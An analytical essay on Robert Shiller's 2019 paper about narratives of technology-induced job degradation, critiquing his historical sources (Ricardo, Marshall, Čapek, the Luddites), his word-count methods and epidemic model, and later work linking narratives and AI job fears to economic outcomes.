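# Robert Shiller's 2019 paper on fears that technology degrades jobs

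## What the paper argues and what it means by job degradation

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist, won a third of the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for empirical work on asset prices (Nobel Prize page, *Robert J. Shiller*). His *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now* (2019) is a short history of the fear that machines make work worse. Economists who write about machines and jobs mostly discuss technological unemployment, which is unemployment caused by new machines or methods. Shiller thinks this leaves out a good part of what people have worried about, because they have also feared that the jobs still open to them would be more monotonous, lower in standing, less free and less meaningful.

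Shiller calls the paper a brief history of thought, and the journal version is twelve pages long. The evidence is mostly quotations from scripture, old newspapers, economists' books and a play, with some charts of how often certain words appear in print. There is no statistical test. Quotations can show what people feared, but not whether jobs got worse or whether the fear changed the economy, and it is easy to mistake evidence of the fear for evidence of the other two.

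### From conference draft to journal article

Shiller presented the work in Atlanta on 4 January 2019, at a session that the Society for Policy Modeling ran with the American Economic Association. The listing in the American Economic Association's programme, *Technology, Productivity, Growth, and Jobs* (2019), has a title ending "Job Degradation and Loss Then and Now" and quite a different abstract. It starts with the Luddites, the English workers who broke textile machinery from 1811, and notes that fear of machines grew in depressions. Then it asks whether such fears might grow in feedback with any new disturbance in the economy. Creativity, identity and meaning do not come up. (Shiller went back to fear of job loss as a cause of recession in June 2026, as Roytburg (2026), in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*, reported.)

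In his draft for the session, *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now* (2019), Shiller dropped "and Loss" from the title and added job quality to the abstract. The paper appeared in February as National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) Working Paper 25536 and Cowles Foundation Discussion Paper 2168. The final version is in the *Journal of Policy Modeling*, volume 41, issue 3, pages 477–488.

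Between January and February, Shiller revised the abstract to describe part of people's concern as "a perceived decline" in job quality, rather than "a decline". The January wording could be read as saying that jobs did get worse, while the February wording commits him only to saying that people believed they had. He also changed the ending. In January, he suggested that new kinds of jobs, mentorship and duties of citizenship might help prevent further increases in inequality. In February, he based the case for new kinds of jobs and mentorship on human welfare in general, which looks like a decision to treat good work as worth having for its own sake.

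### Narratives

Shiller uses "narrative" to mean a telling of a story that gives the events a meaning, often with a lesson, which people then use to interpret what is happening around them. This is narrower than the common use of the word for any story or sequence of events. "The mill bought new looms and forty weavers left" is a sequence of events. It becomes a narrative when someone adds "and that is what machines do to skilled men." A father who hears it and decides not to apprentice his son to a weaver is using it as a forecast. Shiller calls a narrative used this way a "proto-economic model", one that anybody can follow.

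In *Narrative Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Shiller (2017) defined a narrative as a simple story or explanation that many people want to bring up because it stirs other people's feelings or seems to serve their own interests. The 2019 paper keeps the idea that narratives spread like epidemics but defines them more loosely. Its definition covers a single newspaper article with a moral, whereas the 2017 definition would require evidence that people wanted to pass the article on.

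Shiller argues that stories about jobs are among the most vivid because people spend most of their lives working and define themselves by their work. Even people in low-prestige jobs, who may not take great delight in telling their story, have one about what they contribute to their family and society. If they lose the job, they can lose that story as well as the wage.

### Job degradation, step by step

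Shiller considers workers who lose their jobs to labor-saving machinery, which does tasks people used to do. The fear people voice most is that these workers will face unemployment and poverty. Shiller points to a neglected fear, that they may well find other jobs but the new work will be "demeaning". He says the spell of unemployment may not be the dominant concern, but offers no survey that ranks the two fears.

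Jobs can also degrade without unemployment or new machines. In the January draft, Shiller points out that firms can routinize and standardize jobs, reducing them to the narrow tasks that machines cannot do yet, and that this may do the same damage to the meaning of work. His example is the chain store, which many local communities have banned.

So job degradation, as the term is useful here, is a worsening of the work open to people, in pay and standing or in job quality, whether or not they become unemployed. Job quality is what work offers besides pay. Shiller's abstract names four aspects of it:

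- creativity as against monotony
- the individual's sense of identity
- the power to act independently
- the meaning of life

That list is the closest Shiller comes to a definition. He gives no scale for any of the four items and no rule for judging a job that improves on one and worsens on another, as when a cabinetmaker gives up a workshop for more varied work under a boss. Such measurement was possible, and in the same year Howell and Kalleberg (2019), in *Declining Job Quality in the United States*, set out to document how American job quality had changed. Shiller's paper offers evidence that people said job quality had fallen or would fall, but no way to check whether it did.

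Shiller treats job quality and economic inequality as separate concerns, and one can change without the other. If every job in a country became equally dull at unchanged pay, income differences between people would stay the same. Doubling top salaries would increase inequality but would not lower job quality if nobody's daily tasks changed. Social standing belongs partly to both concerns. Shiller observes that the story of a person's job affects that person's rank among others, and rank is relative, as income differences are.

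Suppose a machinist earns $30 an hour cutting metal parts. She reads the drawing, decides the order of the cuts, picks the speed, and adjusts by ear when the tool starts to chatter. Her firm then buys a machine that follows a program written by an engineer in the office. She keeps her job, hours and pay, but now she clamps the metal in, presses start and watches. Of the things Shiller lists, she has lost most of her power to act independently, most of the variety in her day, and perhaps her sense of being a machinist.

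None of this changes the unemployment rate, the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. If 5 of the town's 100 machinists were out of work both before and after the new machines arrived, the rate is 5 percent both times. Average pay and the gap between high and low earners have not changed either. If the firm had laid her off and she had taken three months to find a packing job at the same wage, the statisticians would have counted her as unemployed for only those three months, even though her loss would have continued in the new job.

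### Is labor only a cost?

The simplest economic model of a worker leaves out the machinist's loss. Economists commonly write a person's well-being as a function U(C, L), where C is consumption and L is hours of labor. U rises with C and falls with L because the model assumes that people like goods, dislike work, and work in order to buy goods. The machinist's C and L haven't changed, so neither has U. Shiller objects to this assumption in words but doesn't propose a replacement. The obvious one is U(C, L, Q), where Q is job quality, so that a fall in Q makes her worse off at the same pay and hours. A stronger claim is that work itself can raise well-being, so that people would want some work even if they didn't need the money.

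Economists take more account of Q than the bare model suggests. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that disagreeable jobs tend to pay more, and where they do, wages reflect job quality. This happens only if workers can hold out for the extra money, and the machinist got no extra pay.

Shiller supports the bolder claim with the biblical book of Ecclesiastes, which he dates to between 400 and 180 BCE. Its speaker, the Teacher, begins by declaring everything meaningless. By the fifth chapter he concludes that people do well to eat, drink and find satisfaction in "toilsome labor", and that extra goods give their owner little except the sight of them. In economic terms, this reverses the signs on consumption and labor in the utility function. Goods beyond what a person needs add nothing, and toil is bearable, even satisfying, because it is part of a life.

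But the Teacher is more grudging than that. He recommends satisfaction in toil because toil is man's lot, and elsewhere in Ecclesiastes he hates the things he has toiled for. Shiller also cites the poem's long popularity, including the Byrds' number one hit of 1965, "Turn! Turn! Turn!", which Pete Seeger wrote in the late 1950s using words from the third chapter about there being a time for everything. The song omits the lines about satisfaction in labor, so its success is poor evidence that anyone absorbed them.

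Shiller takes the idea of the *Beruf*, or calling, from the Protestant reformer Martin Luther. Everyone has a calling, so the work a person does has religious significance. Shiller paraphrases Luther without citing a particular text. The idea explains why losing one occupation and gaining another at equal pay might still hurt, since the first was part of who the person was. But if every honest occupation is a calling, then so is watching a machine, and a believer might find in the doctrine a reason to put up with a degraded job.

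The secular example comes from the front page of the *Connecticut Courant* of 4 July 1785. A farmer recalls that he once thought of selling his farm because life there seemed a dull repetition of the same labors and pleasures. Then he began to fear that the world had no room for him. He describes his wife knitting under the trees and praising his straight furrows, and the independence he feels when he steps onto his own land. The example suits Shiller's purpose because it covers monotony, identity and independence in a few paragraphs. But the farmer never mentions machines, as Shiller concedes. Shiller adds only that one can imagine the farmer not entirely welcoming a machine that made his plowing unnecessary.

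A further difficulty, which Shiller does not raise, is that the farmer is a fictional character. All three passages come from the second letter of Crèvecoeur's *Letters from an American Farmer* (1782), whose narrator, James, was invented by a French-born writer who had farmed in New York. The newspaper was reprinting a book published in London three years earlier. Shiller supposes that only the man and his wife live on the farm, but one paragraph after the passage about knitting, James remarks that his "negroes are tolerably faithful and healthy". Enslaved people were part of the household whose independence he celebrates. His spirits lift when he enters his land because he owns it by "exclusive right", and a mechanical plow would not have taken that ownership from him.

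Another passage in the book supports Shiller's guess better. In the first letter, James's minister, who also farms, says plowing is his most agreeable task because he can think while he does it, and that he has composed many sermons behind the plow. He might well have resented the machine because he would have missed the monotony.

### Forerunners

Economic historians had already drawn Shiller's main distinction. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) identified three worries about technology: that machines will replace workers, that technology dehumanizes work, and that technological progress is running out. They argue firmly that the second applied to the early factories, where the problem was the low quality of the work rather than a shortage of it. They describe employers using fines and locked gates on workers who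 were used to coming and going as they pleased, a concrete example of losing what Shiller calls the "power to act independently". They also quote the economist Lawrence Summers on the premise that leisure is good and work is bad, and on the need for economics to recognize the satisfaction of making a contribution, so Shiller's complaint about utility functions was already in circulation by 2014.

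Shiller writes that human psychology will not let people neglect the need for meaningful work. Mokyr and colleagues find it plausible that the work ethic is a product of culture and could fade as the economy changes, and they point to the landowners who for centuries lived pleasantly without working. In a summary of their article for the LSE Business Review, they are skeptical that changing work patterns will bring a widespread lack of meaning. If they are right, the fear Shiller describes may be specific to societies that build identity around jobs. Shiller's sources cannot settle the question because a series of texts praising work fits either view.

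The NBER version's reference list omits their article, as well as Karl Marx and Harry Braverman, the two writers a sociologist would probably cite first. Marx's theory of alienation, in his 1844 manuscripts, holds that wage workers become strangers to what they make, to the activity of making it, to other people and to their own human capacities. This overlaps a good deal with Shiller's four aspects, but Shiller attributes the pressure mainly to the machine, whereas Marx attributes it mainly to the fact that someone else owns the machine and directs the work.

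In *Labor and Monopoly Capital: The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century* (1974), Braverman argued that managers deliberately separate the planning of work from the doing of it, because simplified tasks are cheaper to hire for and easier to control. One of his examples was computer-controlled machine tools, for which he saw no technical reason why the machinist could not write the program. Critics have replied that he romanticized the old crafts and paid too little attention to workers who resisted or gained new skills. Still, he supplies a mechanism that Shiller's paper lacks, and researchers can look for it by asking who plans a job and how long it takes to learn.

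## The historical writings about machines and work

Shiller relies on writers from the 1790s to the 1960s to argue that people feared worse jobs, not just fewer of them. Most of these writers feared something else, usually poverty or unemployment, and some weren't afraid at all. He left out two of the best passages for his argument, though both are in works he quotes from.

### Land and slaves

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine asked why civilized countries had so many poor people. Shiller concedes that Paine never mentions labor-saving machinery, but reads him as worried that there were too many workers. Shiller also compares Paine's landowners to the people who might own robots today.

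The comparison works for ownership, since in both cases the owner of the scarce thing collects the income. But Paine blamed poverty on the land system, not on a surplus of workers. He held that the earth was once common property, and that private ownership of cultivated land had dispossessed more than half the people of every nation without compensating them. He wanted to tax estates at death, at a tenth or more, and pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, as a right rather than charity. He also complained that employers grew rich by paying too little for labor, which is hard to reconcile with Shiller's remark that Paine did not seem to think of labor as a factor of production. So Paine's subject is poverty and, to some extent, low pay.

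Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 removed the seeds from cotton far faster than people could by hand. Shiller reasons that if machines were replacing the labor of enslaved people, slaveholders should have worried about the price of the people they owned. His search for articles linking slave prices to labor-saving machinery "produced only a little", and he does not name the archive or the search terms. The one article he quotes, from the New Orleans *Picayune* of August 1859, denies that southerners had this fear. It mocks a Philadelphia newspaper for claiming that the South opposed such machinery because "saving labor depreciates the slave".

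Slave prices generally rose until the Civil War. The usual explanation is that cheap ginning made cotton profitable on far more land, so planters wanted more people to grow and pick it. Enslaved people had more work to do but did not benefit from the rising price of their labor, because they were not the ones selling it.

### Ricardo's horses

In 1821 the economist David Ricardo added a chapter to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* admitting he had been wrong about machinery. He had thought labor-saving machines were good for everybody, because prices would fall and the capital that had employed the dismissed workers would soon employ them to make something else.

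He now wrote that he had been wrong to suppose that whenever a country's net income rises, its gross income rises too. Gross income is everything the country produces, including what the workers live on. Net income is the part left for landlords and capitalists. An employer cares about net income, but the number of workers a country can support depends on gross income.

Shiller quotes this passage with "suggestion" where Ricardo wrote "supposition", "economy" for "country", and "labourers" for "the labourer". He also gives the chapter's title as "On Machines" instead of "On Machinery". These differences don't change the argument, although "suggestion" slightly implies that somebody else had put the idea to Ricardo.

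Ricardo's simplest illustration is a farmer who replaces men with horses. In a version with invented numbers, a farmer pays ten men ten sacks of grain each a year. They grow 120 sacks, so he keeps 20. He then finds that he can dismiss five men, spend their 50 sacks on keeping horses, and harvest 130 sacks.

| Sacks of grain a year (invented) | Ten men | Five men and horses |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 120 | 130 |
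| Wages | 100 | 50 |
| Keeping horses | 0 | 50 |
| Farmer's profit | 20 | 30 |

The farmer's profit has gone up by half, and the fund that feeds the workers has halved. Even the total harvest has grown, so the five men would be right to take no comfort from hearing that the country was richer. The farmer could hire one of them back with his extra ten sacks, if he happened to want a servant. To support all five and keep his old profit, he would need a harvest of 170. (Shiller notes that the economist Wassily Leontief later turned the comparison around, with horses as the ones that machines made redundant.)

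Ricardo's main example, which involves a machine, is harsher because total output falls. A capitalist with £20,000 spends £13,000 of it on wages each year, gets back goods worth £15,000, and lives on the £2,000 difference. One year he sets half his men to building a machine. At the year's end he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. He is no worse off, since his capital is still £20,000 and his profit is still £2,000, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

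Shiller overstates Ricardo's claim when he writes that manual labor could see its fortunes collapse, "just as Ricardo insisted". Ricardo wanted to prove only that machinery may reduce the gross product. He thought that inventions usually came gradually, and that savings from the larger net income would soon build up a bigger fund than the one the workers had lost. He also warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad and lose more jobs that way. Other economists did not go even as far as Ricardo. J. R. McCulloch discussed Ricardo's case in the 1830 edition of his textbook and held that improvements in machinery do not tend to reduce the demand for labor and usually increase it.

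Ricardo feared unemployment and hunger. He wrote nothing in this chapter about what the work was like, and he counted a greater demand for "menial servants" among the ways machinery could help the laboring classes. For Ricardo, a plowman who becomes a servant in his old employer's house no longer has a problem. Shiller does not mention the passage, although the plowman ought to be his central case, as someone who lost one job, found another and found it demeaning.

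### Marshall and the new tasks

By 1890 the standard answer to Ricardo was that machines also create work. Alfred Marshall gave a version of this answer in *Principles of Economics*. Shiller quotes a rule from the same book, that machinery will sooner or later take over any manufacturing operation that people can reduce to doing exactly the same thing over and over.

Shiller leaves out the sentence just before that rule in the 1920 edition. In it, Marshall reports that trade union publications were full of complaints that employers were giving unskilled laborers, "and even their wives and children", work that had once required the skill and judgment of a trained mechanic. These complaints show how workers themselves described job degradation.

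Marshall himself was more optimistic and thought machines replaced workers' dexterity but not their judgment. The old Swiss watch trade was divided into about fifty low-paid occupations, each making one small part. American manufacturers had automatic machines that made tiny screws from steel wire. Each machine displaced many skilled workers who had strained their eyes through microscopes all day, but minding it took enough intelligence and responsibility to earn very high pay. Marshall admitted that this was an extreme case, but he believed that average wages in the new watch factories were higher too. In printing, he thought cheaper presses created more work for proofreaders, engravers, photographers and the people who built the presses. He did not think everyone benefited, and he mentioned the lifelong suffering of the handloom weavers. Shiller quotes him as calling monotony at work an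 evil of the first order only when it makes the worker's whole life monotonous.

Marshall, then, took the worry about worse work seriously and mostly rejected it. Shiller uses him chiefly as a forerunner of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who spoke at the same Atlanta session. In the summary on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019), they distinguish three effects of automation:

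- **displacement**, when a machine takes over a task that a worker used to do
- **productivity**, when cheaper production leaves people with more to spend, which creates jobs elsewhere
- **reinstatement**, when the new way of producing things includes new tasks for workers

The invented farm can illustrate all three effects. The horses displace five men. If the farmer spends his extra ten sacks on a servant, the productivity effect puts one man back to work. If 20 of the 50 sacks for keeping horses are wages for a groom and a harness-maker, these new tasks employ two more. That leaves two men without work, a result that could not be predicted without the numbers.

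Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the United States had more displacement, slower productivity growth and less reinstatement in 1987–2017 than in the previous forty years. Marshall's own period looks much better. Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode studied an American government survey from the 1890s that compared hand and machine production task by task. New tasks, such as maintaining steam engines and packing goods for distant markets, took up five times the share of working time that the abandoned hand tasks had.

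Shiller concludes that job creation by machines is "not a theorem in basic economics". He is right. It is a regularity that has held better in some periods than in others. But his conclusion is about the demand for labor, and even a theorem would not have settled the question of job quality. In the 1890s data, the new tasks outweighed the old ones while the jobs got narrower. A craftsman had needed to know how to make the whole product and run a small business, while a factory worker needed to know only one or two tasks and could learn them on the job.

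### Čapek's robots

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, is set in a factory that makes artificial workers. Shiller is mistaken when he writes that it gives "no space" to the thought that robots might make anyone unemployed. Čapek (1923) raises the subject in the opening scene of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair. The business manager, Busman, explains that factories must buy robots at once or go under. Helena Glory, a visitor who wants to liberate the robots, asks if the factories will get rid of all their workmen. "Of course," he answers. Later in the scene the builder, Alquist, remarks that all the workers in the world will be unemployed, and Domin, the general manager, agrees. The Czech original, where this scene is a prologue, has the same exchange. In the next act Helena recalls that American workmen revolted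 and smashed the robots, and that people gave the robots firearms to use against the workmen.

Shiller could fairly have said that the play gives little space to unemployment, since the plot soon moves on to robot armies, the end of human births and a massacre. The mistake is unfortunate because the scene supports his argument better than the lines he quotes from it, which are about robots being the cheapest workers. Domin promises that once robots do everything, goods will cost practically nothing and people will be free from "the degradation of labor". Alquist replies that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness". In the second act he is still laying bricks, and he prays for mankind to return to its labors. When the robots kill everyone else, they spare him because he is a worker. He and Domin disagree about whether work or the loss of it degrades people, which is more or less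 the disagreement Shiller is writing about.

Shiller also derives "robot" from the Czech word for slave, which is close but skips a step. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *We mark 100th anniversary of the word "robot"*, traces it to *robota*, forced labor, which in practice meant the days of work that peasants owed their lord. English writers had already borrowed the word in that sense. *robot / android*, an entry on the Wordorigins site, gives an example from 1839, in which John Paget complains that collecting rent in "robot" rewards idleness because nobody specifies how much work a day must contain. The word therefore began as a name for a bad kind of work and came to mean the worker only through Čapek. In a 1933 newspaper piece, which appears in translation in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), Čapek recalled that he had considered *laboři*, and that his brother Josef, who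 was painting at the time, suggested "Roboti" instead, mumbling it with a brush in his mouth.

### The automation debate of the 1960s

The three 1960s writers on machines whom Shiller discusses disagree with one another more than his brief treatment suggests. Robert Theobald, who is closer to Domin than anyone else in Shiller's history, asked in *Free Men and Free Markets* (1963) what was good about keeping people on an assembly line. He was unenthusiastic about policies to promote employment, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income so that they could find something more meaningful to do. He shared Shiller's interest in purpose and meaning, but thought existing jobs were already degraded and machines offered a way out of them.

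George Terborgh wrote *The Automation Hysteria* (1965) to attack what he called a "huge spate of alarmist literature" predicting mass unemployment. Shiller introduces him only as "one observer", but his reference list includes the Machinery and Allied Products Institute, a trade association for companies that made machines, among the book's publishers. Terborgh's complaint is reasonable evidence that alarming books were appearing, but weaker evidence of how many people believed them, since he had an interest in making the alarm look hysterical.

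Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *The Shape of Automation* (1966) that machines might do the jobs of physicians, company presidents and professors as well as manual work. Shiller adds, apparently as his own inference, that this prospect leaves people in those jobs unsure of finding other work with as much purpose. Simon was not an alarmist, and in the same year he called automation a bogeyman that drew worry away from real problems.

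### What the workers asked for

Shiller gives no rule for choosing these texts. In January 2019 he went straight from Čapek to Theobald, and by February he had added Terborgh and Simon. Apart from Čapek, all the writers on machines he discusses wrote in English, and nearly all of them were economists or professional authors. Passages like these show that someone had a fear or had heard of one, but not how common it was or whether weavers and clerks shared it. Someone looking for confidence in machines could fill twelve pages just as easily, starting with McCulloch.

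None of the passages Shiller quotes about machines comes from a person who expects a machine to leave him in a worse job. The closest passages are ones he left out, Marshall's union complaints and the speeches of Alquist, who is a character in a play. Petitions, union minutes and workers' letters would be better places to look for this fear.

The Luddites are the obvious example, but Shiller mentions them only to date Ricardo's change of mind. They are hard to study because Parliament made frame-breaking a hanging offense in 1812 and they seldom signed their names, but some of their letters and songs survive. Maneschi, writing about Ricardo and machinery, says broad segments of the working class saw machines as a threat to their livelihood. That description fits the croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears and faced machines that did the same job. It fits the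 framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who began the movement in 1811, less well, because they already made stockings on a machine, a hand-powered frame invented more than two hundred years earlier.

The knitters objected to how hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, were using the frames. Hosiers were cutting piece rates and hiring "colts", workers who had not served an apprenticeship. They were also selling "cut-ups", stockings cut from a wide sheet of knitted cloth and sewn together, which fell apart and damaged the whole trade's reputation. Bands of Luddites often broke the frames of hosiers who did these things and left other hosiers' frames alone. In the song "General Ludd's Triumph", the frame-breaking is to continue until custom and law establish "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price".

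These complaints were parts of one problem. Apprenticeship limited the number of knitters, which held up their pay, and it taught them to make stockings that lasted. A hosier who could sell cut-ups did not need the training and saw no reason to pay for it. It would be hard to use Shiller's distinction to sort the knitters into those who feared for their income and those who feared for their standing. They also cared whether the stockings they made were any good, a concern missing from his list of what work offers besides pay.

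## Word counts, the spread of stories and the comparison with AI

Shiller also counted words, which could in principle show how common a fear was. Google Ngrams is a tool that charts how often a word or phrase appears in scanned books, as a share of all words or phrases of that length, year by year. Shiller uses it to date these rises:

| Word or name | When it rose in books | What Shiller connects it with |
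|---|---|---|
| automaton | late 18th century, and still in use | the Turk, a chess-playing machine of 1769 |
| technological unemployment | 1920s and 1930s | fear of new machines |
| automation | 1960s | a second wave of that fear |
| Triple Revolution | 1960s, briefly | automation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights |
| Robert Theobald | 1960s, then a steep fall | his 1963 book on guaranteed income |
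| creativity | late 20th century | perhaps a reaction to machines that lacked it |

The Turk was a dummy in Turkish clothing attached to a cabinet full of machinery. A chess master hid inside and worked the arms, and the Turk beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin at chess. Shiller dates the popularity of the word "automaton" from this story. But people also used the word for clockwork toys and for a person who acts without thinking. That last sense is close to what he means by a degraded job, but a word count doesn't distinguish it from the others.

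Shiller's explanation of "creativity" is a guess, which he signals with "perhaps." Another possible explanation is that the psychologist J. P. Guilford told the American Psychological Association in 1950 that its members had neglected the subject, and they then studied it a great deal. Shiller gives no evidence that robots are a better explanation than Guilford's speech.

The January draft includes two of these charts. One shows the words for robots, and the other shows Theobald briefly overtaking the eminent economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson. The NBER version drops both charts but keeps the claims, and it adds the finding about "technological unemployment", also without a chart.

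The robot chart in Shiller's draft has a smoothing of 3, according to its caption, so each point averages that year and the three years on either side. If a word appeared only in books from 1963, the chart would show a low plateau from 1960 to 1966. Smoothing therefore makes a sudden fashion look gradual and seem to start earlier than it did.

The comparison of economists favors a public figure like Theobald over a scholar like Arrow. A search for a person usually needs the full name, since "Arrow" alone would also match the ordinary word, but economists mostly cite each other by surname. Theobald also signed the 1964 memorandum that gave rise to the phrase "Triple Revolution", so the rows for his name and that phrase partly record the same event.

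Shiller also searched Google Scholar for "work" together with "the meaning of life". He found many articles in psychology, counseling and ethics journals but noticed none in economics journals, which he blames on academic specialization. The result may have more to do with his search phrase, since an economist with the same interest would probably write "job satisfaction" or "nonmonetary incentives". In 2018, Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier published an article on work as a source of meaning in the American Economic Association's *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

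### Stories as epidemics

Shiller reads rises and falls in word use as epidemics. In his 2017 address, Shiller borrowed a model of disease that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick had published in 1927. It divides a population into S, the people who have not caught the story, I, the people now telling it, and R, those who have stopped. The number of tellers changes according to

dI/dt = cSI − rI

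Here c is the contagion rate and r is the forgetting rate. In each period, cSI is the number of new tellers, who appear when someone who knows the story meets someone who doesn't, and rI is the number of tellers who lose interest. Dividing both by I, each teller recruits cS others per period and drops out at rate r, so the story spreads while cS is greater than r.

The 2019 paper shortens this condition to a contagion rate above the forgetting rate, which leaves out why stories fade. In the basic model, the contagion rate c and the forgetting rate r stay constant, and a story fades because S, the number of people who haven't yet heard it, falls as it spreads.

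Shiller's example has 100 people, one of whom starts the story, with c = 0.005 and r = 0.05. S, the number of people who have not heard the story, starts at 99, so cS is 0.495, about ten times r, and the number of tellers grows. It peaks when S has fallen to 10, because cS then equals r. At that point about 67 people are telling the story and 23 have stopped. The number of tellers then declines, even though nobody has refuted the story and it is as catchy as before.

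As a story spreads from person to person, the number of people telling it rises and then falls. Many charts of word use have the same shape, but other processes can produce it too. American unemployment went from about 3 percent in 1929 to about 25 percent in 1933, and was below 2 percent by 1944. If authors had written about technological unemployment whenever many people were out of work, without getting the idea from one another, use of the phrase would still have risen and fallen. Shiller finds that the phrase was becoming more common in the 1920s, when American unemployment was mostly low, which slightly supports his account. Better evidence would be the phrase spreading from one town or trade to the next when unemployment was no higher there.

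The model is also so flexible that it is hard to think of a curve that would count against all its versions. Multiplying c and r by the same number changes the speed of an epidemic but not its shape, so a story can run its course in days or in decades. In another version, people who have dropped a story can catch it again, and the story never quite dies out, which would fit "automaton".

Shiller acknowledged most of these problems in the address. He called the model a metaphor, warned that word counts are a limited way to study narratives, and admitted that economists cannot easily rule out reverse causality, in which the economy changes the stories. In the 2019 paper, he leaves out these cautions and states flatly that narrative epidemics change what people do and drive economic fluctuations.

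### What the scanned books contain

Word counts can mislead even about how authors write, because the mix of books changes. Suppose a word appears 10 times per million words in technical books and once per million in all others. If technical books make up 20 percent of the collection, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 per million. If their share grows to 50 percent, the average becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The word's overall frequency nearly doubles, though its frequency within each group of books stays the same.

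*Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (2015), by Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds, showed that scientific writing made up a growing share of the collection through the twentieth century. That growth would tend to raise the counts for terms like "automation" and "technological unemployment". It cannot explain why a phrase later became less common, so counts that rise and then fall are more reliable than counts that show only a long rise. The count for "creativity" is probably the least reliable.

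They also pointed out that the collection resembles a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts once, as does a monograph that forty people read. Ngrams therefore measures what authors published, but an epidemic of fear would depend on what the public read and repeated. Counting newspaper articles as well as books would partly address this problem. Shiller did so in 2017 when he charted the Laffer curve, a diagram relating tax rates to tax revenue, but for the words about machines he reports only books. The book data in his 2017 charts and 2019 talks ended in 2008, so he had no count for the "Now" in his title.

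### Measuring narratives in company reports

Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, tried to measure both the spread of narratives and their effect. They used about 100,000 annual reports that American public companies filed with the securities regulator from 1995 to 2018. They counted the positive and negative words in each report, using a dictionary made for financial writing, and classed a company as optimistic if its balance of the two was above the median for the whole sample.

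Employment grew by about 3.6 percentage points more over the year at optimistic companies than at pessimistic ones. The managers seem to have been acting on a mood rather than on knowledge of good news to come. Flynn and Sastry found that optimistic companies went on to have lower stock returns and falling profitability, and that their sales forecasts were more likely to prove too high.

Optimism also appeared to spread between companies. When the share of optimistic companies rose by 10 percentage points, a company's chance of being optimistic the next year rose by 2.9 points. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only about two dozen years of data. When Flynn and Sastry allow for shocks that all companies share in a given year, the margin of error triples and the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A similar estimate for spread within industries remains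 distinguishable from zero under the same check.

They then put these numbers into a model of the whole economy, in which falling optimism accounted for 32 percent of the lost output in the recession of the early 2000s and 18 percent in the Great Recession of 2007–2009. Those shares drop to 9 and 5 percent if the model assumes that income has a stronger effect on people's willingness to work.

Both headline figures concern general optimism, not machines. Flynn and Sastry studied machine narratives separately, using Shiller's book *Narrative Economics* (2019), which has a chapter on each of nine recurring stories. For each chapter, they found the 100 words that best distinguished it from company reports, and counted a company as holding the narrative if it used those words more than the median. The list for automation and AI includes "worker", "job" and "machine", but also "question", "suggest"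 and "show".

Flynn and Sastry gave each narrative a score for its tendency to go viral. Leaving out a term that is tiny in these cases, the score is the narrative's persistence within a company, plus its spread between companies, minus one. A narrative that scores above zero can take over from a small start. Labor-saving machinery scores 0.21 + 0.28 − 1 = −0.51, and automation and AI scores 0.21 + 0.15 − 1 = −0.64. These are the two lowest scores among the 38 narratives in their final list. They do not estimate how either one affected output in a recession.

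This is only a small problem for Shiller, because companies write annual reports for investors, and a company that mentions machines may simply be selling them. The data would not capture a bookkeeper's fear of being replaced. The study makes it more believable that moods affect hiring, but it doesn't show whether fear of machines is one of them.

### From robots to AI

The NBER version of the 2019 paper never uses the words "artificial intelligence". It only implies the comparison with AI, in remarks about who will own the robots and whether people will still want services that are "uniquely human". Shiller's book *Narrative Economics* makes the comparison explicit. In a September 2019 talk on the book, he listed its nine narratives, including "Laborsaving Machines Replace Many Jobs" and, separately, "Automation and Artificial Intelligence Replace Almost All Jobs".

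The difference between "many" and "almost all" matters for job degradation. If machines take many jobs, the people who lose them can move to others, which may be worse, but few jobs would be left to degrade if machines took almost all of them.

One of Shiller's slides quoted Albert Einstein, who in 1933 blamed the Depression largely on technical progress. Einstein thought machines had reduced the need for labor, so workers had less money and bought less. His explanation depends on machines actually taking jobs, but Shiller's argument in a June 2026 *New York Times* essay, "This Doommaxxing Has Got to Stop", does not. People who expect AI to take their jobs may spend less, and firms that sell less may then hire fewer people. Shiller wrote that fear can "help birth the reality" when millions of people make decisions based on negative expectations.

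His evidence, as Roytburg reports it, is mainly historical:

- Only about 2 percent of American households owned stock in 1929, so the crash could not have caused the Depression by itself. Sudden uncertainty about future income made consumers cut their spending, and that deepened it.
- Journalists called the downturn of 1957–58 the "Automation Recession", but later accounts treated it as an ordinary cyclical dip.
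- A recent study found that one of President Franklin Roosevelt's radio talks, in 1935, raised spending more in cities where more people could hear it.

The first item supports the idea that fear about income can deepen a slump, although that fear was not specifically about technology. The second shows that people can wrongly blame machines, but not that this blame does damage. The recession had begun before journalists could name it, and it ended within a year. The Roosevelt study is the most useful of the three because it compares places with more and less exposure to the same words. But it concerns a president's reassurance, so it does not directly show that warnings from technology executives have the opposite effect.

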